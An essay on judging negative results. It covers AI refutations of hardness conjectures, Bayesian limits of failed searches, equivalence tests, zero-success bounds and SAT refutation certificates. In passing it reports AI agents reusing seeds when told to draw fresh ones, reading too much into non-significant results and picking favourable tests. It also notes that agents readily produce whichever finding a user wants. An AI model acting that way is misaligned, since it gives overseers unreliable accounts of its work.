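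By contrast, OpenAI's October 6 release included a proof of a famous hardness conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Fortnow, the proof was formalized in Lean. The result left Gasarch "1-for-4" on his favourite assumptions.

The belief in the last row of the table has a different origin. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that an algorithm could multiply two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), calls this formula pretty enough to be optimal, like the exponent 2.25. OpenAI nevertheless beat it by a minute amount. Outside contributors then verified the algorithm in Lean and raised κ to 2^−14.38. Even with that improvement,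 multiplying million-bit numbers would take only about one part in 7,000 fewer steps, if the formula gave the full number of steps.

People had overturned neat bounds before. One version of the travelling salesman problem is to find a short round trip through a set of points where no detour is shorter than the direct route. From 1976 the best fast algorithm guaranteed a trip at most 1.5 times the shortest possible, and some researchers tried to prove that no fast algorithm could do better. Gasarch recalls that in 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the factor by 1/10^36.

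Cryptographers trust a new scheme largely because attacks on it have failed. HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that effectively halves its key strength, so a key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take only 2^64. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK wasn't in use yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

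### Why a tiny improvement is enough

The speedup for 3SUM is far too small to matter in practice. Going from n² to n^1.9992 divides the number of steps by n^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, this removes under 2% of the steps, and the list would need more than 10^376 numbers before the work halved. Alman and Vassilevska Williams add that the constants these formulas leave out are enormous.

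The conjecture was that for every positive ε, no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps. An algorithm with ε = 0.0008 disproves it, whether or not the algorithm is useful, just as three zeros disprove the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero.

ETH has a slightly different form, because it claims that some constant c works against every algorithm. To refute it, an algorithm has to beat 2^(cn) for every c, however small, once n is large enough. The new algorithms do this because the factor log log n/√(log n) eventually falls below any constant, though only at enormous values of n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules (variables and clauses). Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, find that when there are only a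 few rules per switch, the time the proof guarantees is worse than that of trying every setting until the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has over a billion digits. Anthropic's version does better, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) still finds that its bound starts to help only when the number of rules is thousands of digits long.

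So the practical claim that nobody can quickly solve the hardest 3-SAT instances with a million variables has lost no support. People often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as shorthand for that claim, but ETH is only about what happens as the number of variables grows without limit.

The refutations matter more for results that depended on the conjectures. Researchers had shown that many other problems must be hard if 3SUM is. Those reductions are still correct, but Fischer (2026) points out in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that they are no longer evidence that the other problems are hard. They don't show that the problems are easy either. For example, 3SUM reduces to finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, but no reduction is known in the other direction, so the new 3SUM algorithm doesn't give a faster algorithm for the geometric problem. It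 is now an open question whether that problem can be solved in less than n² time.

### What the failed searches had in common

Some of the people who failed had come close. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had earlier tried a similar approach, modifying a fast matrix multiplication algorithm to compute only the desired entries. Those attempts started from other algebraic identities and failed, while the version that works starts from an identity Schönhage published in 1981. The earlier failures were evidence about those other identities but provided little evidence about 3SUM.

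Others had overlooked an easier route. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) solved 3SUM faster than n² in about five pages, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. The algebraic part uses a trimmed version of a standard technique that Björklund and three colleagues had described in 2010 for a different purpose. Connecting it to 3SUM took some new ideas, but in an area that specialists in these problems know well. One researcher had circulated some similar ideas at a workshop in 2022. Human researchers could probably have found the algorithm years earlier.

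The same paper shows how quickly a failure can lose its value as evidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams couldn't extend their speed-up to k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers that add up to zero, for k of 4 or more. They suggested, plausibly, that this was because nobody knows how to break such a problem into smaller ones of the same kind efficiently. The following month, Chan and colleagues achieved a speed-up for every odd k.

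A shared belief can also lead researchers to all search in the same direction. Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model disproved it in 2026. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suspects that people made little progress because they thought the conjecture was true. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says she believes the experts who studied the AI's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Failed attempts to prove a conjecture should therefore not be counted as failed attempts to refute it, even though both are work on the same problem.

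The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, are a similar case. The question was whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Scientific American reports that most experts usually left out a term for an outside force because they assumed it made no difference. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the term might be crucial. OpenAI's agents then found a flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force.

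Hardness conjectures discourage searching. Fischer compares them to signposts marking where not to look, because a faster algorithm for any problem whose hardness depends on the conjecture would refute it, and searching for one directly seems pointless while the conjecture stands. This prevents a lot of wasted effort if the conjecture is true, but if it is false, people stop looking, and the resulting lack of success may seem to confirm it.

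### The arithmetic of repeated failure

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a shared blind spot matters. Let p be the probability, before anyone tries, that a faster method exists. Let q be the probability that every attempt fails even though the method exists. If no method exists, every attempt is certain to fail. After all the attempts have failed, the probability that a method exists is

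p·q / (p·q + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 1/2, and 50 teams each have a 5% chance of finding the method if it exists. If their chances are independent, q is 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The formula then gives a 7% chance that the method exists, so someone who started out undecided now has good reason to think it doesn't.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the method, if it exists, lies in a blind spot that all the teams share, where none of them can find it. Then q is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.077, or about 0.35, and the probability that the method exists is 26%. After a thousand failures, that probability would still be 23%, whereas without the blind spot it would be practically zero.

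The 5% chance assumed for each team also matters. If each team had only a 1% chance, 50 independent failures would leave the probability at 38%. Nobody knows these numbers for a real conjecture or can work them out from a count of failed attempts.

The old failures count for less once a stronger searcher is available. After the 50 failures, the probability that a method exists is still 26%, with 22 points coming from the blind spot the teams share and 4 from bad luck. A failure by a fifty-first team of the same kind would only lower it from 26.1% to 26.0%. Suppose instead that a searcher without the blind spot has an even chance of finding any method that exists. Success would settle the question, and failure would lower the probability to 15%, a far larger drop than another thousand failures of the old kind would produce.

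A success on one problem also changes how much evidence failures on similar problems provide. After October 2026, it would be reasonable to think shared blind spots are more common than they seemed. If the 30% in the example becomes 60%, the same 50 failures leave the probability at 39% instead of 26%. The probability is higher because the people who worked on the problem were less likely to succeed than everyone had assumed, not because anyone has learned anything new about the problem itself.

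### When AI is the one that fails

The same reasoning applies to AI's own failures, which are now numerous. Since OpenAI's October system solved under 10% of its problems, we can assume it has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample to a false conjecture. For someone who thinks the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, a failed run should lower the probability that it is false only from 50% to 47%. The actual chance of finding a counterexample varies widely between problems, but an unexplained "the AI couldn't do it" is worth about this much as evidence.

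How much a failed search shows also depends on the effort behind it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each. By comparison, TVP World reports that the Navier–Stokes result took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Even a search of that size would not amount to 10,000 independent attempts, because copies of one model probably share many blind spots. Consecutive runs of Fujimura's agent similarly came up with matching research ideas.

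A search sometimes fails only because the model stopped too soon. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, once its users told it not to give up.

An AI's failure to solve a problem can also go out of date within weeks as evidence that the problem is beyond AI. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weak form of a result about games in which the players share quantum entanglement, and left the stronger form open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that he gave the stronger form to GPT 5.5, which made little progress. About a month later, a more capable OpenAI model had proved it.

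A failed search is worth more as evidence if the method's success rate on similar problems is known. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, has searched for counterexamples to open conjectures, and some of the reported searches found none. To judge such a result, a reader would want to know how often the same setup finds a counterexample when one exists.

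In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models find counterexamples to incorrect programs. They collected 324 wrong solutions that people had submitted to programming contests, leaving out any that random testing could break in a minute. For each one, a model had to write code that produces an input on which the solution gives a wrong answer. They had a correct solution for every problem, so they could check the models' inputs automatically. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a counterexample for under 9% of the wrong solutions, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Showing the models a correct solution helped very little.

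At that rate, if such a model searched for a failing input and found none, the program was almost as likely to be wrong as before the search. These scores are from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Smithsonian Magazine lists the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, among the problems settled in 2026. The mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved it with one of Anthropic's models, in a much harder search than any in the 2025 test. But famous successes don't show how often these models succeed, because they leave out the false statements the same models failed to refute.

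Measuring the rate requires a supply of statements known to be false. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a way to make them in bulk by dropping one assumption from a theorem that Lean has already checked. If the assumption was necessary, the new statement is false. The method is meant to train models to find a counterexample and prove in Lean that it works, but fresh statements made this way could also serve as positive controls. If a search tool misses most of them, its failure to find a counterexample to an open conjecture is little evidence that the conjecture is true. A good score is less conclusive, because counterexamples to altered textbook theorems may be much easier to find than counterexamples to a conjecture that has remained open for decades.

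### What the refutations show about other conjectures

Three refutations and one proof don't mean that three quarters of hardness conjectures are false, partly because the refutations were not independent. A single algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, along with several related ones. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that SETH, a stronger version of ETH, implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refuted SETH. Counting every conjecture refuted in October could therefore give a large total from only two discoveries.

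False conjectures of this kind are also easier to settle than true ones, because one algorithm is enough to refute them. Proving the 3SUM conjecture, had it been true, would have required a lower bound for computers in general, and nobody knows how to prove such bounds. The Unique Games Conjecture is only a partial exception, because it claims that certain problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, which could also be proved by finding one construction, in this case a reduction. True conjectures of the 3SUM kind will mostly stay open while AI refutes the false ones, so a tally of settled cases will make beliefs about hardness look less reliable than they are. Fortnow noted that none of the October 6 results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

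Researchers have begun to propose replacements. Gasarch suggests that no algorithm for 3SUM beats n^1.5, "at least until AI gives" one that does. The failed attempts to beat n² support this weaker claim too, since any algorithm that beats n^1.5 also beats n². For 3-SAT, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) recommends a 1990 hypothesis that rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every positive ε. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, because their exponent, n·log log n/√(log n), grows faster than n^(1−ε) for any such ε. The paper shows that many results based on ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

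For geometric problems, Fischer proposes to start from the task of finding four or more evenly spaced numbers in a set of whole numbers up to N. No known algorithm for this task improves on N² time by a factor of a power of N. As evidence that the task is hard, he cites past failures to find a faster algorithm and the fact that the new algorithm belongs to a family of algebraic methods suited to problems that combine three quantities. As far as he knows, nobody has usefully extended those methods to four.

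This is better evidence than another count of failures because it deals with the method that succeeded elsewhere, but it covers only that method. In their October paper, Alman and Vassilevska Williams gave similar reasons why satisfiability problems differ from 3SUM, and concluded that refuting the conjectures about satisfiability problems might require other techniques. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH with other techniques.

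## Replacing "no effect" with a numerical bound

How much evidence a failed search provides depends on probabilities that nobody knows. A quantitative experiment is easier to judge, because the scatter in its results shows how large an effect it could have missed. A researcher can then replace "the method has no effect" with a bounded claim such as "in this setup, the method changes accuracy by less than one point".

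### Why a non-significant result is not "no effect"

Suppose a researcher trains a model several times with a new method and several times without it, and average accuracy is 0.2 points higher with the method. The standard error of this difference is 0.5 points, which is roughly how much the difference would vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment.

The conventional next step is to calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the method did nothing. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Here the difference is 0.4 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.69.

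Many people would write this up as "no effect (p = 0.69)". But the experiment could easily have missed a method that adds a full point. Its power to detect a true effect of size δ is approximately

power ≈ Φ(δ/SE − 1.96),

where SE is the standard error and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With δ = 1 and SE = 0.5, the power is 52%, so the experiment would miss a one-point improvement about half the time.

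A 95% confidence interval shows the problem. It is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95% of repeated experiments. In the example, the interval runs from −0.78 to 1.18, so it includes both 0 and 1.

*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz et al., 2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76–85% of those discussing a non-significant finding treated it as a sign that the effect doesn't exist. AI agents that analyse data also handle significance badly, though often by overstating the evidence for an effect. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane et al., 2026) observed agents reading too much into non-significant estimates and relying on whichever test was most favourable.

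### Two one-sided tests

No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero. It can show that the effect is too small to matter, once the researcher has said how small that is. The equivalence margin, Δ, is the largest effect, fixed in advance, that would still count as no effect worth having. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests. The researcher first assumes that the true effect is Δ or more and checks whether the data contradict this, then does the same for an effect of −Δ or less. For an estimate d, the two test statistics are

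z_U = (d − Δ)/SE and z_L = (d + Δ)/SE.

At the usual 5% level, the data show equivalence if z_U is below −1.645 and z_L is above 1.645. With few runs, a slightly larger number replaces 1.645. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645·SE, to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate.

With a margin of one point, the example narrowly fails:

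| | Original experiment | Four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard error | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% interval | −0.62 to 1.02 | −0.21 to 0.61 |
| z_U | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| z_L | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Equivalent within one point? | Not shown | Shown |
| Power to detect a true gain of one point | 52% | 98% |
| Chance of showing equivalence if the true effect is zero | 28% | 98% |

Quadrupling the data halves the standard error. If the estimate stays at 0.2, the researcher can then say that any effect is smaller than one point. The original experiment was a poor test of that conclusion, because it had only a 28% chance of supporting it even if the method has no effect.

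An effect can also be both statistically significant and negligible. With enough data, the confidence interval for a true gain of 0.1 points will exclude zero while staying well within the margin.

Narrow margins are expensive. Lakens gives the number of observations needed for each of the two methods as

n = 2(z_α + z_{β/2})²/Δ²,

where Δ is now measured in standard deviations of a single observation, α is the error rate of each test, β is the accepted chance of failing to show equivalence when the true effect is zero, and z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 5% and β = 20%, n is about 17/Δ². If training runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of one point, a half-point margin takes about 70 runs of each method, and a margin of a tenth of a point takes about 1,700. An agent that runs each method three times is nowhere near either.

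### Choosing the margin

The margin should come from the decision the result will inform. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, researchers in back-pain trials use a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because that is the smallest change at which patients say they feel slightly better. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) base a margin on a mechanism. If a drug halves a muscle's force, and acid could explain this only by lowering the muscle's pH by about 0.3, then showing that the pH changed by less than 0.1 is evidence against acid as a sufficient explanation.

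Machine learning often has no such anchor for the margin. Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably test, which would be about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people in each group. This is practical, but a team with less money gets a wider margin, so its finding of "equivalent" rules out less. Such a finding is useful only if the margin is stated next to the word "equivalent".

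Researchers can also cheat by choosing the margin after seeing the results. With a margin of 1.1 points, the original experiment would have succeeded. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a 2026 paper on whether language models can report on their own computation, avoids this choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data would support. For the accuracy example, that margin is |d| + 1.645·SE, which is 1.02 points for the original experiment and 0.61 for the larger one. Readers can then apply their own standard, and someone who cares about a half-point difference will see that neither experiment rules it out.

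### Zero successes in n attempts

Some negative results are counts, such as "the agent failed in all 96 attempts". If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to α:

p_upper = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 0 successes in 96 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 3.1% at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) and 4.7% at 99% (α = 0.01). Medical researchers often approximate the 95% limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. This shortcut, called the rule of three, also gives 3.1% here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for studies that found no side effects, but adds that readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

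Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, applied the formula to research agents to test whether an agent's result depended on its experiments or whether a similar agent could have reached it by reasoning alone. In one task, an agent had to work out how four design choices affect a program that makes predictions from data on yacht hulls. The agent knew how two of the 16 combinations performed, measured eight more and predicted the other six. Its completed table scored 0.77 out of 1. Then 96 fresh agents with the same model and budget tried to match it without new measurements. None reached the required 0.72, and the best scored 0.46. A second task, with radar data, also had 0 successes out of 96. Ning and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.0468, the 4.7% above.

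This limit applies to a single attempt by that model with that budget. If the true success rate were 1%, all 96 attempts would still fail 38% of the time. At a rate of 4.7%, 50 attempts would have a 91% chance of producing at least one success. So the result doesn't show that the table can't be obtained without measurements. Getting the limit below 1% at 99% confidence would take 459 straight failures.

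In another of the team's tasks, a packing puzzle, a fresh agent found two solutions that beat the original. Even if such successes are rare, these two refuted the claim that the original result was unreachable.

### Absent, or undetectable here

A tight bound is uninformative if the experiment couldn't have detected an effect. A positive control checks for this by testing something already known to work. In the accuracy experiment, the researcher could add a technique known to improve this kind of model by about a point. If the experiment misses that improvement too, its null result for the new method is only weak evidence. If it detects the improvement, it would probably also have detected a one-point effect of the new method.

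A positive control has to resemble the task being tested. Ning and colleagues ran 45 positive controls for each of the yacht and radar tasks, and all of them passed, but an agent only had to copy a marker from one file to another and declare itself finished. This shows that the agents could read and write files, but not whether they could have found a good table. The study's runs in which fresh agents were allowed to take measurements are a better control. In those runs, 9 of 30 agents reached the required score in the yacht task and 16 of 30 in the radar task, so the scoring could detect a success and agents of this kind could achieve one with the right information.

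A researcher can also plant an effect of known strength. Rewolinski and colleagues gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to the coding agent Codex and asked for an answer between 0 (a strong no) and 100 (a strong yes). They then replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones in which the other variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. The answers moved towards yes as the planted effect grew, except in two datasets where the effect ran in the opposite direction to the one in the question.

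As a negative control, they also shuffled the data to destroy any real relationship. For one dataset, the agent's answers on the real and shuffled data overlapped by 84%. That overlap could mean either that the relationship doesn't exist or that the agent can't detect it. Planting a signal about as strong as the weakest relationship that would matter can help tell these apart.

Bayes factors are a way to weigh "absent" against "present" with the data alone. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Using it requires saying in advance how large the effect would be if it existed. Suppose that effects of methods like this one follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is then

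BF = √((SE² + τ²)/SE²) · exp(−(d²/2)·(1/SE² − 1/(SE² + τ²))).

With τ = 1 point, the original accuracy experiment gives a factor of 2.1, which means that the data are about twice as likely if the effect is zero as under the alternative. Researchers often treat factors between 1/3 and 3 as ambiguous. So the original experiment is ambiguous, and the larger one, at 3.05, only just counts as evidence of no effect. A factor near 1 means that the data are about equally likely under both hypotheses, which is the "undetectable here" case.

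*An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, a 2026 psychology paper, simulates how this works in small studies. With 30 participants, a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations and a required factor of 6, 62% of the simulated studies were ambiguous and under 1% wrongly found evidence of no effect. With a slightly smaller effect and a looser required factor of 3, the share of wrong findings rose to about 11%.

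The main weakness of Bayes factors is that they depend on the choice of τ. With τ = 3 points, the original accuracy experiment gives a Bayes factor of 5.6 instead of 2.1, because a small estimate is more surprising if one expected large effects. A researcher could make a weak experiment look like good evidence of absence by claiming to have expected large effects. The 90% interval doesn't depend on τ, so it is worth reporting as well.

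### What a computer can check

A program can recompute all of these numbers from the raw results. It can also confirm that a decision rule existed before the data if someone outside the team holds a dated copy. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), for example, set its margin of 5 percentage points before the main runs but recorded it only in the team's own version history, so outsiders have to trust that record.

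Such rules matter most when a result falls just short. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on how AI agents gather and use evidence, had a rule that it would draw no conclusion about equivalence unless the test had a power of at least 0.8. The power was 0.708, so the paper draws no such conclusion. Ning and colleagues needed to show that the effects of two kinds of uninformative feedback on agents differed by less than 10 percentage points. In the radar task, the interval for the difference ran from −9.5 to 12.9 points, so they reported that part of the study as inconclusive.

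*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a tool called ARATest that also checks the link between a claim and its data. Someone, usually an AI agent, first writes a declaration of which numbers the claim compares, on which cases and with what tolerance. Fixed code, with no language model involved, then looks up the numbers and returns one of three verdicts, "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive". Each violation comes with the numbers that caused it, so anyone can repeat the check.

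ARATest could check only a minority of claims. He and colleagues tried it on 243, mostly from machine-learning papers. An AI reviewer accepted the declarations for 55 of them, and ARATest could connect 54 to data. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated, and 14 were inconclusive. Because the team designed the tool around these same claims, it may do worse on new papers. Of the 189 claims it couldn't check, 123 needed a different method, such as a mathematical proof, and 49 were too unclear.

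Two of the violations were numerical errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. One paper stated that its method trained a model 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the times in its table gave a ratio of 8.66. Four other violations came from mistakes AI made when converting the papers into a structured format, so a "violated" verdict doesn't necessarily mean the paper contains an error.

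Half of the 14 inconclusive cases were due to rounding. One paper reported a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each score could be off by up to 0.05, and the gain by up to 0.1, so the table can't confirm the gain to one decimal place. Of the other seven claims, four held after someone corrected a misreading or reread the claim, two contained small overstatements, and the original raw data settled the last.

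He and colleagues also used agents to run new experiments on released code. One paper's code tests whether two sets of data come from different sources, but it uses a different value for one setting than the paper states. Across 4,000 paired runs, switching to the stated value made the test report a difference 4.15 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval for the change of −5.28 to −3.01. The margin for a negligible change was 5 points, and the interval extends past it, so the verdict was "inconclusive". The setting clearly has an effect, but the data don't show whether the effect is small enough to ignore.

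This kind of check cannot test three important assumptions. The first is that the attempts are a fair sample. In a later series of unsupervised runs, ARATest's agents were supposed to repeat an experiment with fresh random choices. Four batches passed for one paper, but in three of them the agent had reused a seed or a data order from the existing record. The arithmetic was right, but those three batches tested little that was new.

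The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of a commercial-style agent pipeline, gives no p-values because its records might share users, tasks or retries. The 96 attempts in the yacht task all started from identical material, and the model's provider controlled the randomness. If they amounted to only 24 independent attempts, the upper limit would be 17% instead of 4.7%. The saved records aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

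A program cannot determine from the results whether the method was implemented fairly, because a buggy or badly tuned version of an effective method can also produce a narrow interval around zero.

### Using agents to attack claims

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. Agents can produce plausible analyses with almost no effort, and journals prefer positive findings, so the literature could fill up with claims that nobody has tried to refute. But an agent can try to refute a claim as easily as it can support one. Fa and Culjak therefore want every agent-assisted claim that doesn't rest on a new experiment to come with the best available attempt to refute it, and they want reviewers to have their own agents try as well.

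In a demonstration of how easily agents produce conflicting findings, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, the other to find no link, and both succeeded. The first reported that symptom scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every 10 extra units of vitamin D (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per single unit (−0.0050 to 0.0060).

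These findings don't conflict when expressed in the same units. The second agent's interval is −0.050 to 0.060 points per 10 units, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. Both intervals imply that 50 extra units correspond to a change of no more than about a third of a point. Although the agents agreed that any association is tiny, they disagreed about whether to call the result an association. The example still shows that an agent can produce whichever headline its user wants.

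A more serious difficulty with the proposal is that "we tried to refute this and failed" is itself a negative result, only as informative as the attempts were powerful. As proof that the approach is feasible, Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, the system presented in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Given a hypothesis such as "gene A regulates process B", POPPER's agents design a series of tests of the opposite claim, that there is no such link. The system converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no link, and multiplies the e-values together. If the product reaches 10, POPPER accepts the hypothesis, with at most a 10% chance of accepting a false one if the tests are valid. In one example, the first test had a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5, the second had a p-value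 of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67, and the final product was 30.8.

POPPER has no corresponding threshold for concluding that a link is absent. On a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, it accepted 64% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, so about 29% of the hypotheses it didn't accept were true. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, and newer models may do much better.

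The argument from cost is also weaker than it looks. Reanalysing old data costs almost nothing, but Fa and Culjak themselves hold that only new experiments can rule out competing explanations, and in biology those are slow and expensive. The proposal fits machine learning better because an agent can run the new experiment itself, though this still takes effort. Of the 60 unsupervised runs that He and colleagues scheduled, only seven returned complete reports.

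Rewarding agents for refuting claims would give them an incentive to run small, noisy replications, find nothing significant and announce that the effect has failed to replicate, much as the second vitamin D agent found "no link". The proposal is sound if refutations have to meet the same standards as claims. An agent that reports a failed replication should state the largest effect its data allow and show, with a positive control, that it would have detected the original effect.

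## Certificates that a finite search found nothing

An attempt can still succeed after ninety-six failures in a row. If there are finitely many candidates, though, a computer can rule out every one. Anyone told only that the search found nothing still needs to trust the program that ran it. A certificate removes most of that need, because a much simpler program can use it to confirm the claim without repeating the search.

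Many such certificates come from satisfiability (SAT) solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of rules about true/false variables and searches for values that satisfy every rule. A researcher who suspects that an object doesn't exist can describe the object with variables and write its required properties as rules. If no values satisfy all the rules, the object doesn't exist.

### Six points and two colours

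Six points have 15 edges between them, one for each pair, and each edge can be coloured red or blue. The negative claim is that no colouring avoids a triangle with all three edges in one colour.

The encoding has one variable per edge, true for red and false for blue. The six points form 20 triangles, and each triangle needs one rule that at least one of its edges is red and another that at least one is blue. Logicians call such an "at least one" rule a clause. A colouring without a one-colour triangle is a setting of the 15 variables that obeys all 40 clauses.

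If each of the 15 edges joining six points is given one of two colours, some triangle has all its edges the same colour. The simplest certificate of this lists all 2^15 = 32,768 colourings and names a one-colour triangle in each. A computer can check that list instantly, but every extra edge doubles its length. Eighteen points have 153 edges, so a list of their colourings would have about 10^46 entries.

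A SAT solver avoids most of this work. It sets a few variables and follows the consequences that the clauses force. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. The added clauses, in order, form a refutation. Here is the first half of one for the six points, where "12" means the edge between points 1 and 2:

| Line | Added clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 13 and 14 are not all red |
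| 2 | 12, 13 and 15 are not all red |
| 3 | 12, 13 and 16 are not all red |
| 4 | 12 and 13 are not both red |
| 5 | 12, 14 and 15 are not all red |
| 6 | 12, 14 and 16 are not all red |
| 7 | 12 and 14 are not both red |
| 8 | If 12 is red, so is 15 |
| 9 | If 12 is red, so is 16 |
| 10 | 12 is blue |

To check line 1, a program assumes that edges 12, 13 and 14 are all red. Edges 23, 24 and 34 must then be blue, since a red one would complete a red triangle. But those three edges form a blue triangle, which breaks one of the 40 clauses, so line 1 holds. For line 4, the program assumes that 12 and 13 are red. Lines 1–3 then force 14, 15 and 16 to be blue, which forces 45, 46 and 56 to be red. Those three edges form a red triangle, so line 4 holds too. Lines 11–20 repeat the argument with the colours swapped and end in a contradiction. The program can be small because it only follows forced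 steps.

The usual human proof is shorter still. Five edges leave point 1, so at least three of them share a colour, say red. If any edge between the far ends of those three is red, it completes a red triangle, and if none is, the far ends form a blue triangle. The human proof uses the same idea as the refutation, but it covers every choice of three edges and both colours at once, while the refutation has to work through them. It also shows why the claim is true. But a solver can produce a refutation without anyone having thought of this idea.

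Five points make a good positive control for the encoding. Colouring a pentagon's sides red and its diagonals blue produces no one-colour triangle. If a solver reports that no such colouring exists for five points, either the solver has a bug or the list of clauses is wrong.

### Three large refutations

The same method has settled problems for which nobody has a short human proof.

| Problem | Largest size with a solution | First size without one | Refutation |
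|---|---|---|---|
| Colour edges, no one-colour triangle | 5 points | 6 points | 20 lines |
| Split 1 to n into two groups, no a² + b² = c² within a group | n = 7,824 | n = 7,825 | almost 200 terabytes |
| Split 1 to n into five groups, no a + b = c within a group | n = 160 | n = 161 | 2 petabytes |
| Place points, no empty hexagon | 29 points | 30 points | 312,418 parts, checked as they appeared |

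The second row is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) gave each number a variable for its group and each triple two clauses. This made 18,944 clauses for numbers up to 7,825, which simplification reduced to 14,672 clauses on 3,745 variables. They divided the problem into a million cases and solved it in about two days on 800 processor cores, or 35,000 core-hours. Dividing the problem took about 22,000 of those hours. A separate refutation showed that the million cases cover every possibility.

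Checking took another 16,000 core-hours. Even compressed, the refutation filled 14 terabytes, so the team published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided the cases. Anyone can use this file to regenerate the refutation and then check it, but regenerating it takes about 13,000 core-hours, so a sceptic still has to repeat some of the original work.

The team also found why no valid split extends to 7,825. Every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so 7,825 completes a triple in whichever group it joins. This explanation is satisfying, except that the claim about every valid split still depends on a computer search.

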